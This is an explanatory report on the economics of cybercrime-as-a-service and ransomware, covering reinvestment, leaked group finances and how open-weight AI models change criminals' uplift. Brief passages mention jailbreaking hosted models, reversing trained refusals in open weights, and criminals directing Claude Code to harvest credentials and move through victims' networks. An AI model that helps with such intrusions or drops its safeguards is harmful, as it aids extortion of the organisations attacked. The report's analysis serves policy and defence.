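# Criminal Reinvestment and the Spread of Open-Weight AI Capabilities

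## Cybercrime as a service economy, open-weight models and uplift

Few people who commit fraud, extortion, data theft or other cybercrime for money build their own tools. They buy or rent software, stolen passwords, servers and money-laundering services from other criminals, a trade that researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. In recent years criminals have also gained access to AI models that write fluent text and working code, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. How much these models add to the trade depends on what criminals earn, what they spend it on, and which part of their work holds them back.

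### From tools to services

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small and fairly skilled group of people committed computer crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes them as meeting on bulletin boards, writing their own programs and prizing technical mastery. During the 1990s the web brought in apprentices, known as script kiddies or "skids", who ran other people's tools without understanding them. Some skilled members began selling their tools, which were hard to use, so a side business grew in helping buyers set them up. Sellers eventually found that they earned more by combining the tool and the help into one package and charging for access.

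Cybercriminals also specialised. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) lists what an early spammer had to run alone: email delivery, address lists, shop websites, hosting, a stock of goods, card payments and customer service. By 2015, a dozen parties might share the work of one scam. The paper sorts these parties into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell to other criminals and would have no income if victims stopped paying.

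The clearest example of this change is Zeus, a program that appeared in 2007, sat inside the victim's web browser and stole banking logins. Its developers at first sold copies for several thousand dollars each, but the source code leaked in 2011. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, explains that the market for the program itself then disappeared, but many would-be users could not make it work, so other people began to configure and maintain it for them for a monthly fee.

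Hutchings and Clayton explain in *Configuring Zeus* why renting suits both provider and customer. The provider earns more by supplying the same service to many users. The customer pays less upfront, leaves maintenance to someone else and is less likely to end up with nothing. A rented service is also harder to copy than a program, which any buyer can pass on.

Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, websites that knock a chosen target offline for a fee, and found that they spent most of their time on tedious maintenance and customer support. Forum moderators who were paid at all often got around $20 a month. When a competent server administrator quit, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and its customers. But renting lowers the skill barrier for buyers to nearly nothing, as the researchers wrote in *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post about the same work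 on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

Commoditisation turns a scarce skill into a standard product that unskilled buyers can use. *Plug and Prey?* (2018), a study of online anonymous markets, links it to outsourcing, because newcomers can buy what they cannot do themselves from specialised suppliers. The extent of commoditisation is less certain than the phrase "service economy" suggests. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two studies that searched underground forums for as-a-service advertisements and found only a limited number. Perhaps the critical parts of a crime are hard to outsource. Or perhaps much of the work needs only ordinary IT skills and no secrecy, so criminals can hire freelancers who never learn what the job is for. However, Akyazi's eleven-year study of Hack Forums, cited in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), found that supply and demand remained stable even after the authorities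 took down major marketplaces.

### Who does what, and who pays whom

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for their recovery. In the early form, which *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) calls commodity ransomware, one person usually wrote the program, spread it as widely as possible and asked every victim for a fixed sum. Ransomware-as-a-service, widespread since 2019, divides the work. Operators supply the software, the payment portal and often a site for publishing stolen data if the victim refuses to pay. Affiliates carry out the attacks. Some affiliates get in through an initial access broker, a specialist who, according to the security training organisation SANS, does the hard work of breaking in and then hands the access on. The victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the attackers, who route it through other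 services to hide its origin. Operators charge affiliates a commission or a flat monthly fee. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of each payment, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026). On a ransom of $1 million, the operators would take $150,000 to $200,000 and the affiliate would keep the rest, less whatever the broker and the launderers charged. Closed groups such as Cl0p stay outside this market, writing their own software and carrying out their own attacks. For the other groups, the chain of suppliers matters more than the brand, which is why *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against concentrating on particular strains.

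A phishing kit is ready-made software that imitates a trusted site, such as a bank's login page, and collects what the victim types into it. The developer writes and updates the kit and sells it, often by subscription. The customer picks the victims, sends them the messages, and uses or resells the stolen credentials. Under a flat subscription, the developer is paid whether or not the customer steals anything, whereas the income of a ransomware operator on commission depends on how well its affiliates do. LabHost, which police disrupted in April 2024, was one of the largest phishing platforms in the world, according to Europol's *Organised crime online*. Customers also pay other suppliers. In October 2025 police made arrests in a Latvian network that rented out phone numbers from 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Europol reports that most of the frauds that relied on the service involved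 phishing, and that it had helped users open more than 49 million online accounts.

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where large numbers of workers use phones and computers to draw strangers into fake investments or romances over weeks of conversation. They rely on human labour and sell nothing to other criminals. Typically, a landlord rents buildings and provides security to one or more fraud companies. The companies pay recruiters for workers, many of whom answered a false job advertisement and cannot leave. The workers receive a small wage, a commission or nothing. Victims send money to accounts or cryptocurrency wallets the company controls, and launderers take a percentage for moving it on.

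Some of what each industry earns goes back into it. Reinvestment here means spending criminal revenue on the means of further crime, rather than consuming or hiding it. One offender can both reinvest and save. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) recounts the case of a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied a gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts to place his version above the real one. Police found that £323,000 had passed through his PayPal accounts and that he had put £200,000 of it into cryptocurrency. The adverts count as reinvestment if earlier frauds paid for them, while the cryptocurrency was savings.

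### Open-weight and hosted models

An AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets through training and that determine how it responds. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, where the model answers users' requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the advantages of open-weight models: users can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, pay only for computing, and rely on them not to change or disappear. These advantages could appeal to fraudsters as well as to legitimate users such as hospitals.

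Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm. Most of them depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are published.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can improve them as gaps appear | Still in the model, but often easy to reverse |
| Monitoring and filters | The provider can check every request | They work only where somebody chooses to run them |
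| Account bans | The provider can shut a user out | A private copy needs no account |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation |

Trained refusals, the first row, are a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. Publishing the weights does not remove them, and they may put off a casual user, but AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models hardly impeded its own tests of their hacking ability. A company that offers an open-weight model on its own servers can still watch its customers and ban them, but a banned customer can run a copy elsewhere. Hosted models do not keep criminals out altogether either. Europol notes that fraudsters often rely on public models which they have "jailbroken", meaning that they have found prompts that get around the refusals. The provider of a hosted model can at least notice this and respond.

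Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. On AISI's hacking tests in 2026, the lag was four to seven months, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare before an ability becomes available without the provider's controls.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a user, compared with what they could do without it. It therefore depends on what other tools the user already has. In an invented example, a fraudster can write ten convincing messages an hour by hand and forty with a newly published model. The uplift is thirty messages an hour if he would otherwise write by hand, but only five if he already rents a kit with templates that let him produce thirty-five.

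Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that of the tools and models already available. It describes the effect of publishing a model, whereas uplift describes how much a model helps a given user with a given task, so one can be high while the other is low. If an equally good model was already free to download, the fraudster still gets his thirty or five messages an hour from the new one, but its release adds next to no risk because he would have got the same from the old one. Conversely, a model that gives each user a little help adds a lot of risk if it reaches very many users who had no help before. Sending more messages also doesn't necessarily cause more harm. If the fraudster has no bank accounts in which to receive stolen money, the extra five an hour may earn him nothing.

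### Two expectations

One expectation is that open-weight models will increase criminal revenue, and that criminals will reinvest some of it in developing more tools. A group with revenue can hire developers, rent computers, adapt a model for crime, and sell the result to people who could not have built it themselves. Those buyers' crimes bring in more revenue, some of which pays for further development. Because the weights are published, no model provider can cut off access. Europol similarly expects AI in general, not only open-weight models, to lower the barrier to entry and let criminals work faster and on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme case the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which a lone buyer gets the equivalent of a whole gang as a largely automatic package. They stress that it is hypothetical.

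The rival expectation is that criminals already have cheap tools and are limited by other things. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method older than they were. Phishing kits had barely changed in 15 years when Collier and Clayton wrote, and the people who do most of the direct harm usually succeed by choosing targets, combining bought parts and persisting, rather than through technical skill. Hughes and colleagues call their minimal case "Vibercrime", after "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write programs that the user does not understand. In this scenario, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, beginners turn out a glut of fragile products, and business models stay the same. Even then, more people may enter the trade.

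The two sides disagree about where in a criminal business AI makes a difference. Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage account, taken from Anderson and colleagues, of how a new kind of cybercrime grows. Certain preconditions have to exist, entrants get over barriers such as skill, they compete to find a way to scale up, they run into bottlenecks, they keep growing where defenders are absent or ineffective, and finally saturation sets a limit. A bottleneck is the step that limits an operation's total income, and for many criminals it is dull work such as cashing out or managing customers. Saturation is the fall in return per attempt as more criminals pursue the same victims in the same way. If AI only lowers the skill barrier, newcomers will run into the same bottleneck and total harm may hardly change. If it eases the bottleneck, the first expectation looks much stronger. AI's effect could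 well differ between a phishing kit, where the technical work is already done, and a scam compound, where the work is conversation.

Neither camp is neutral. Collier and Clayton argue that police forces and security companies gain from describing attacks as sophisticated, and the same incentive applies to warnings about AI. The sceptical case comes largely from one overlapping group of researchers around the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and its main source is forums where lower-level offenders talk. Hughes and colleagues, whose early findings favour the modest scenario, say that serious organised crime is not their focus.

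The Zeus leak is the closest precedent for making a capable criminal tool available to everyone, and it offers some support for both sides. Free source code led to many new variants. One of them, GameOver Zeus, had no central server to seize, and an international operation took it down only temporarily in 2014. But every user still needed a configuration file to tell the program which websites to attack and how, and those files were hard to write. Hutchings and Clayton describe a study of 11,000 of these files, which overlapped so much that the study's researchers concluded criminals were sharing, selling or stealing them rather than writing new ones. The difficulty of writing them seems to have limited the number of websites that criminals attacked.

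## What criminal groups earn and how they spend it

People who expect AI to feed a cycle of criminal revenue and better tools assume that criminals reinvest a good part of their earnings. Outsiders can rarely check this. Ransomware groups are a partial exception because their victims pay mostly in Bitcoin, whose public ledger (the blockchain) records every transaction, and because people hostile to the groups have published some of their internal records.

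### Conti's accounts

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of Conti's internal chat messages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) uses the chats to reconstruct what the group earned and spent.

The researchers searched the messages for Bitcoin addresses, which work like account numbers, and found 666. To learn what each address was for, they read the ten messages before it and the ten after. They labelled an address "salary" if a worker had asked a manager to send his pay there, and "reimbursement" if someone was claiming back the cost of a tool or service. One researcher labelled each address, and a native Russian speaker on the team helped with the criminal slang. As a check, three of them independently labelled the same 100 posts. Their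 agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then looked up how much money each address had received.

This worked well for wages and expenses but found only five addresses that had received ransoms, because Conti dealt with its victims through a separate portal. Many known ransoms had split immediately into two exact shares, one for the core group and one for the affiliate, so the researchers looked for other payments that had split in the same way, had come from a reputable exchange, and had later reached an address in the leak. They also accepted payments from one large, unidentified cluster of addresses, which they suspect belongs to a firm that pays ransoms for victims. This added $83.9 million in likely ransoms. About $65 million of that came through the unidentified cluster, so the income figure depends heavily on their suspicion being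 right. They assigned the earlier payments to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, which the same people appear to have run.

| Traced money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ransoms found in the chats | $3.4 million |
| Conti ransoms already in a public dataset | $17.1 million |
| Likely Conti ransoms | $57.4 million |
| Likely Ryuk ransoms | $26.5 million |
| **Total income** | **$104.4 million** |
| Salary | $21.9 million |
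| Addresses used for both salary and reimbursement | $5.4 million |
| Reimbursement | $3.8 million |
| **Total expenses** | **$31.2 million** |

Conti's known expenses equal 30 per cent of its known income, but this ratio doesn't measure its reinvestment rate because both totals are incomplete and cover different periods. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone, while the expenses include only what people claimed in the leaked chats. The income also includes likely Ryuk ransoms sent to addresses first used before March 2020, whereas the chats begin in June of that year. Excluding those ransoms raises the ratio to 40 per cent.

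The affiliates' share distorts the ratio further. Victims paid the $104.4 million, but much of it went to affiliates rather than the core group. When Conti split payments with affiliates, it kept between 5 and 40 per cent, most often 20. If it had kept 20 per cent of everything, its income would have been about $20.9 million, well below the $31.2 million it apparently spent. Either the group usually kept a larger share or, more likely, much of its income is missing from the data.

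Not all of the $31.2 million counts as reinvestment either. Wages mostly keep an operation running at its present size, and some payments look more like profit than pay, such as the $1.2 million sent to addresses claimed by one manager, known as tramp. Reimbursements, which come closest to spending on tools, total $3.8 million, or $9.2 million with the mixed addresses. That is 4 to 9 per cent of the traced income.

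The chats also show part of Conti's wage bill. A manager called mango reported a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people. His main team of 52 cost $97,447, or less than $1,900 each. Sixteen reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, cost $23,347, and a research team of six cost $12,500. About a quarter of the budget went on these two groups, whose jobs might count as research. But mango ran only one part of Conti, and the job titles don't show whether these people were looking for new flaws or working out how to get past the latest antivirus update.

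Koven (2022) gave a broader measure in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Koven*, presented to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis. She said that 16 per cent of all funds sent by ransomware operators in 2021 went to tools and services for attacks, up from 6 per cent in 2020. These included server hosting, stolen passwords and ready-made access to victims' networks. She allowed that some of the payments might have been money laundering. The figure is a share of outgoings rather than profit, and it leaves out payrolls like Conti's because it counts payments to outside sellers.

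### LockBit after the police action

Until 2024 LockBit was the largest ransomware service in the world. In February of that year police from several countries seized 34 of its servers and arrested two affiliates, and in May the authorities named its administrator. The group launched a new version, LockBit 4.0, in December. On 7 May 2025 an intruder broke into the "panel", the website affiliates used to run their attacks, and published its database. The data covered a little over four months.

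LockBit let affiliates collect ransoms in their own wallets and then send it a 20 per cent commission. It could trust them to pay because only the administrator held the tool that unlocked a victim's files. Gray, Manatova and colleagues matched the database to the blockchain in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* and found commissions arriving within 24 hours of the ransoms.

They identified 118 genuine victims. Of these, 81 negotiated and 18 paid, for a total of $2.46 million. A single ransom of $2.1 million made up 86 per cent of that, and the other 17 victims paid about $21,000 each on average. Only ten of the 75 registered users earned anything. LockBit's own commissions came to $466,143, enough to cover mango's payroll at Conti for about three months, or for less than one month without the $2.1 million ransom.

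New affiliates were supposed to pay $777 to join. The panel held more than 3,600 invitations, but Gray and colleagues could find only 12 payments, worth $9,449. Some recruits paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its transactions, and LockBit may have waived the fee for others. Even if everyone who registered had paid, the fees would have totaled less than $57,000. The low price did let in beginners. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) report in *Inside LockBit* that the panel tagged 62 of its 75 users "newbie".

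Gray and colleagues calculate that 11.5 per cent of successful LockBit 4.0 infections ended in a payment, compared with 54 per cent under the previous version, based on figures from Britain's National Crime Agency. The true drop may be smaller. The agency's figures include only 148 attacks, although LockBit's website alone listed 1,876 victims of that version, and they give 80 as both the number of paying victims and the number of affiliates who received money. The agency seems to have counted affiliates, not victims. If so, the matching figure for LockBit 4.0 is 18.5 per cent, because ten of the 54 affiliates who prepared an attack were paid, and those 54 had only four months to succeed. LockBit clearly did decline, and Castaño and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80 per cent after the police operation.

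As far as anyone can see, LockBit did not reinvest what its new version earned, though it may have paid for that version out of older savings. Castaño and colleagues presume that the group kept its 20 per cent partly as profit and partly to pay for further operations, but their own tracing shows little sign of the second use. The addresses that received commissions had generally not sent the money on by the end of May 2025. Vojtáš (2025), in *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions*, also found them largely untouched, and thinks the group was waiting until it could withdraw the money without attracting police attention.

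### The leading groups in 2026

Qilin named 338 victims on its website in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other group for the third quarter in a row, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). The security company Rapid7 estimates that Qilin made $193 million between July 2025 and March 2026. According to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), Rapid7 based this estimate on average payments and payment rates recorded by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, rather than on tracing the money. Since Qilin's affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of each ransom, its operators would have received $29 million to $39 million over the nine months, though nobody outside the group knows how they spent it.

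More is known about The Gentlemen, which came third with 166 victims. Its founder was an affiliate of Qilin and left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. He attracts affiliates by letting them keep 90 per cent of the proceeds. Rapid7 estimates that The Gentlemen took in $52 million over the same nine months, which would leave the operators about $5.2 million, plus whatever the founder earns from attacks he carries out himself.

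Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes the part of the group's internal chats that was leaked in May 2026. Nine accounts took part. The group bought access from brokers, installed new data storage and set up a powerful computer for guessing passwords. These are modest purchases for a group of that rank, and the team was far smaller than the one mango had managed at Conti. The comparison with Conti is rough because Conti employed many people for work that The Gentlemen may leave to affiliates, and because the leak is incomplete.

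LockBit has returned to fourth place. It listed 163 victims in the same quarter and requires a deposit of about $500 from those who join. Check Point Research cautions that some of these listings may be recycled or fictional. Victim lists are also a poor guide to income, because groups mainly name victims who have not paid.

### When reinvestment makes a group grow

Reinvestment makes a group larger only if it adds more than the group loses. Let "capacity" stand for everything a group needs in order to operate: staff, working software and access to networks or, in a scam compound, buildings and workers. Then:

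next period's capacity = (1 − d) × present capacity + s × profit

Here d is the share of capacity the group loses each period as software makers patch flaws, police make arrests and affiliates desert. Profit is what remains after the affiliates' share and running costs, and s is the share of profit the group reinvests. For simplicity, one unit of money buys one unit of capacity.

For example, a group with a capacity of 10 might lose a fifth of it each period (d = 0.2) and reinvest 30 per cent of its profit (s = 0.3). It would start the next period with 8 units. A profit of 4 would add 1.2 units, for a capacity of 9.2, while a profit of 8 would add 2.4, for a capacity of 10.4. The group needs a profit of about 6.7 to keep its capacity at 10, so a group can make money, reinvest in every period and still shrink.

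If profit rose in proportion to capacity, the more profitable group would grow by 4 per cent each period without limit. Saturation prevents this by lowering the profit from each unit of capacity, and growth stops once that profit falls to d ÷ s, which is two-thirds in this example.

The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and its resemblance to Conti's 30 per cent is a coincidence. No leak so far gives a real figure for s, but there are reasons to expect it to be fairly high. Hughes and colleagues note that cybercriminals have no major source of outside investment, so they have to pay for growth mostly out of profit. Taking money out of the business is also risky. James Chappell of the security company Digital Shadows, interviewed in SC Media's *After a lucrative year, what will ransomware groups do with newfound capital?*, argued that any payment to a criminal's own pocket leaves a trail, so it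 makes sense to spend the money on the operation instead. However, a criminal can also leave the money unspent, as LockBit's untouched commissions show.

It is easy to overestimate d. Koven reported that the average ransomware strain lasted just over two months in 2021, but she put much of this down to groups changing their names while the same people carried on. Desertion also moves capacity between groups without destroying it. When police disrupt a group, its affiliates look for another, and Check Point Research describes the surviving groups growing as they take them in. According to Arete's *Malware Spotlight*, Qilin reportedly tried to recruit from a rival, RansomHub, in 2025. So d is probably lower for the ransomware trade as a whole than for a typical group.

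Cheaper tools can also turn a shrinking group into a growing one, even if it earns and reinvests no more than before. Suppose new software halves the cost of adding capacity. The group with a profit of 4 still reinvests 1.2, but the money now buys 2.4 units, so capacity rises to 10.4 instead of falling to 9.2. If its rivals get the same software, though, saturation may set in sooner and reduce everyone's profit.

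### Inventing, buying and adapting

Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told SC Media in 2021 that ransomware groups had traditionally grown by doing more of the same rather than by learning to do something new. They bought more access, hired more support staff and offered more money to affiliates. He said they had little need for research because plenty of organisations were making common mistakes.

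The attack on Kaseya that year looked like a change. Kaseya made software that IT firms used to manage their clients' computers, and affiliates of the REvil group used it to infect many of those clients in one weekend. They exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Somebody had either found the flaw for REvil or sold it to the group. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future saw a lot of interest among ransomware criminals in repeating the attack.

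The potential return is large. In early 2025, the closed group Cl0p added about 390 victims in a single campaign against users of Cleo's software. But Check Point Research finds that mass data theft now brings diminishing returns, which weakens the case for paying a high price for the next flaw.

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical that criminals do much research. They write that the cybercrime underground rarely if ever finds new kinds of security flaw, because it lacks the money, skills and equipment. Universities, security companies and government agencies do that work. Criminals are good at adapting mature technology and devising ways to make money from it. Even the people behind Encrochat, an encrypted phone service that organised criminals used, mostly redesigned existing systems.

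These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A group that buys a zero-day is reinvesting, but the seller did the research. Finding another flaw in a particular product is a smaller achievement than discovering a new kind of flaw. Conti, which had a salaried research team, belongs to the serious organised crime that Hughes and colleagues set aside.

More recent evidence from near the top of the trade mostly supports them. In the leaked chats, The Gentlemen relied heavily on publicly available tools and discussed flaws that others had already documented. They wrote their own ransomware and a few other programs, but their most valuable asset was a stock of about 14,700 firewalls they had broken into, mainly through one known flaw. They put their effort into volume, as Meyers would have predicted. A few groups seem to spend money on research, but most of the research that has come to light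 applies other people's discoveries.

Free AI models should push spending further in that direction. As Hughes and colleagues note, essentially nobody in the underground could build a leading model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool for sorting stolen documents would bring a group an extra $200,000. Developing a suitable model would cost $50 million, and adapting it to the job would cost $40,000. Without a free model, the group spends nothing, because the project would lose money. Once somebody publishes a good enough model, the group spends only the $40,000, all of it on adaptation, and makes a profit of $160,000. A free model also discourages the rare group that could afford to develop its own, since rivals can download a substitute for nothing.

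The Gentlemen seem to have spent money on using open-weight AI models. Members discussed using Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese families of such models, for coding and other technical tasks. In April 2026 they shared an uncensored version of Qwen and rented a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models, to analyse data, according to the timeline in Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis*. The security company KELA reports that the administrator said he had built a control panel with AI in three days, but stressed that someone had to understand the AI's output and correct it by hand. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce the cost of that expertise, and a group without such a person would have to hire one.

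## Ransomware: which steps AI makes cheaper and what limits income

The Gentlemen used AI for coding and data analysis, but a ransomware attack involves much more. The attackers get into a victim's network, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, copy data, encrypt files, negotiate, and launder any payment. Criminals have used AI in nearly all of these steps, but making one step cheaper adds much to a group's income only if that step is the bottleneck.

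### What each step costs

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the company Darkweb IQ in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to a glut of cheap access that is hard to use. Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to initial access brokers in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the ransoms it traced. It will have missed some payments to brokers, but ransomware groups as a whole would apparently save little even if access were free.

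AI already helps attackers break into systems. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation that collected passwords and other credentials on a large scale with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results without a person directing every step). In leaked chats, members of the ransomware group Black Basta discussed using ChatGPT for the more routine work of phishing, fixing faults in their tools and checking stolen email addresses, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British security think tank RUSI. Help with phishing could matter a good deal, since half of the 2,158 ransomware victims surveyed for Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026*, all of them organisations, traced the attack to a phishing or malicious email.

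Moving through a victim's network has no market price, because affiliates usually do it themselves. This skilled work is part of the reason they keep most of the ransom. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access points, keep track of stolen passwords and move through victims' networks. The attacker still supplied the access details and told Claude Code what to do with them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* cites research on another lone hacker, who used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks.

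Copying data takes little effort, but finding the valuable parts takes time and often requires knowing a foreign language. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* gives the example of a Russian speaker who might not realise that a file called "Fatura" is a Turkish invoice. A language model can search for debts or trade secrets in almost any language.

The software that encrypts the files can be very cheap. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) cites a 2017 study that found ransomware on sale for $0.50 to $3,000, with a median price of $10.50. Most affiliates instead pay an operator a share of each ransom, which costs far more. AI that could write good ransomware would save them that share only if they could also do without the operator's payment portal, leak site and reputation.

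Some groups avoid the expense by stealing data without encrypting it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, attributes the shift partly to better backups and partly to fines and lawsuits, which make victims fear a leak more than a few days' lost work. In the Sophos survey, 66 per cent of organisations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. Only 2 per cent of the attacks involved extortion without encryption, though a survey about ransomware may well miss victims of theft alone.

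Ransomware operators often include a negotiation chat portal in their service. In mid-2025 one of them, Global Group, began advertising an "AI-Assisted Chat" that it said would tailor messages to the victim's revenue and past behaviour. Another, DragonForce, tells victims it has lawyers on staff. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) concludes that the lawyer is a language model, which only has to sound plausible to frighten a victim about legal penalties.

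The last step is laundering the ransom. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024*, by the US Treasury bureau FinCEN, uses reports of suspicious payments that financial firms send to the bureau. About 97 per cent of the payments were in Bitcoin, which criminals mostly collected in wallets they controlled and then moved through cryptocurrency exchanges. Launderers usually charge a percentage, so larger ransoms cost more to launder, and AI has not visibly reduced that cost.

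### More attacks, fewer payments

Ransomware groups claimed about 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, while the ransoms that Chainalysis could trace fell by 8 per cent to $820 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The 8 per cent fall is misleading because it compares a first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024 and raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects to raise the 2025 figure to about $900 million. A comparison of the first counts shows that income hardly changed and that the money traced per claimed attack fell by about a third.

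Chainalysis credits the low payment rate to better incident response and pressure from regulators. Police action has also broken up large groups, and some of the smaller ones that replaced them use faulty software that victims can undo without paying. Other sources give very different figures for how many victims pay and how much:

| Source | What it covers | Median payment | Share of victims who pay |
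|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Payments traced in 2025 | Just under $60,000 | 28 or 29 per cent |
| Sophos | Organisations with 100 to 5,000 staff, surveyed in early 2026 about the previous year | $769,000 | 48 per cent of those with encrypted data |
| FinCEN | Payments reported by US financial firms for 2024 | $155,257 | Not measured |

Much of the gap in payment size comes from differences in victim size. Sophos leaves out the smallest businesses, and even within its sample the median payment ranged from $50,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million to $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Chainalysis can trace a payment of any size if it knows the criminals' cryptocurrency address. FinCEN sees only what financial firms notice and report, and its figures include some attempted payments. Its figures cannot be used to calculate a payment rate, because firms rarely file reports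 about victims who refuse to pay.

Sophos' 48 per cent payment rate covers only organisations whose data the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56 per cent of attacks. Multiplying the two gives 27 per cent of all organisations attacked, almost the same as Chainalysis' rate, although the two sources define a victim differently and the match may be a coincidence.

The same calculation for Sophos' previous survey gives about 25 per cent, so Sophos' data show no fall in payment like the one from 63 to 29 per cent that Infosecurity Magazine reports from Chainalysis. Slightly fewer organisations paid after encryption, but attackers succeeded in encrypting data more often. The median payment more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025 in Chainalysis' data, but fell from $1 million to $769,000 in Sophos'. Perhaps groups turned from very small victims to larger ones, which would raise Chainalysis'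 median without affecting a survey that never included small victims.

The trend has not clearly reversed in 2026. GuidePoint Security counted 2,279 victims on leak sites in the second quarter, 43 per cent more than a year earlier, and a record 91 active groups. But two of the leading groups, Akira and Qilin, received less money in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

### The break-even ransom

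Galinkin treats a ransomware attack as a lottery ticket. The attacker pays a cost c whether or not he wins, and receives a ransom x with probability p. His expected profit is px − c, so he breaks even when:

x = c ÷ p

Galinkin puts the cost of an attack at $4,200, made up of $3,000 for ransomware, $400 for access and $800 for a loader, a small program that installs the ransomware. If 56 per cent of victims pay, the break-even ransom is $7,500. If only 28 per cent pay, as in Chainalysis' figures for 2025, the break-even ransom doubles to $15,000. To offset such a fall in payment and bring it back to $7,500, AI would have to halve the cost of an attack to $2,100.

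These numbers are illustrative. The $3,000 is the highest price in the 2017 study, the $400 bought access to a thousand machines rather than to one chosen company, and the total omits wages and laundering. The simple version also assumes that every attack succeeds. Galinkin corrects for this with an older Sophos finding that 54 per cent of attacks encrypted data, which raises the first break-even ransom from $7,500 to $13,889. The same correction would raise the second from $15,000 to about $27,800.

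Typical ransoms are well above break-even, so cutting the cost of an attack adds relatively little to its expected profit. The lower of the two average ransoms that Galinkin uses is $170,404. If 28 per cent of victims pay that amount, an attack costing $4,200 has an expected profit of about $43,500. Halving the cost adds $2,100. The attacker would gain as much by raising the payment rate to 29.2 per cent or by collecting ransoms 4.4 per cent larger.

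A group would gain far more if AI let the same people carry out twice as many attacks. If ransoms and the payment rate stayed the same, its profit would double. Whether this is possible depends on what currently limits the number of paying victims.

### Is access the bottleneck?

Lyne and MacColl think that getting into networks is not what limits ransomware income, because so many organisations have poor security that criminals have an effectively unlimited supply of victims. When Cl0p used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have struggled to deal with them all. Lyne and MacColl therefore expect AI that finds new flaws to make little difference to ransomware. They also argue that criminals tend to stick with a method until it stops making money, and that the big advances in ransomware came from organising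 the business better. They think AI will matter most after the break-in, because groups have stolen far more data than they have the time, knowledge or English to read.

Qilin's recent results support them. Using blockchain-tracing data from TRM Labs, GuidePoint Security found that the group named 659 victims in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. But traced payments fell from 65 to 43, and their total fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. Payments can arrive months after an attack, and tracing misses some of them. Rapid7's estimate of Qilin's income, which did not rely on tracing, is many times higher. GuidePoint suggests that Qilin's attacks now do less damage, perhaps because experienced affiliates have left. In GuidePoint's own casework, victims tend to pay only when the attackers have destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover.

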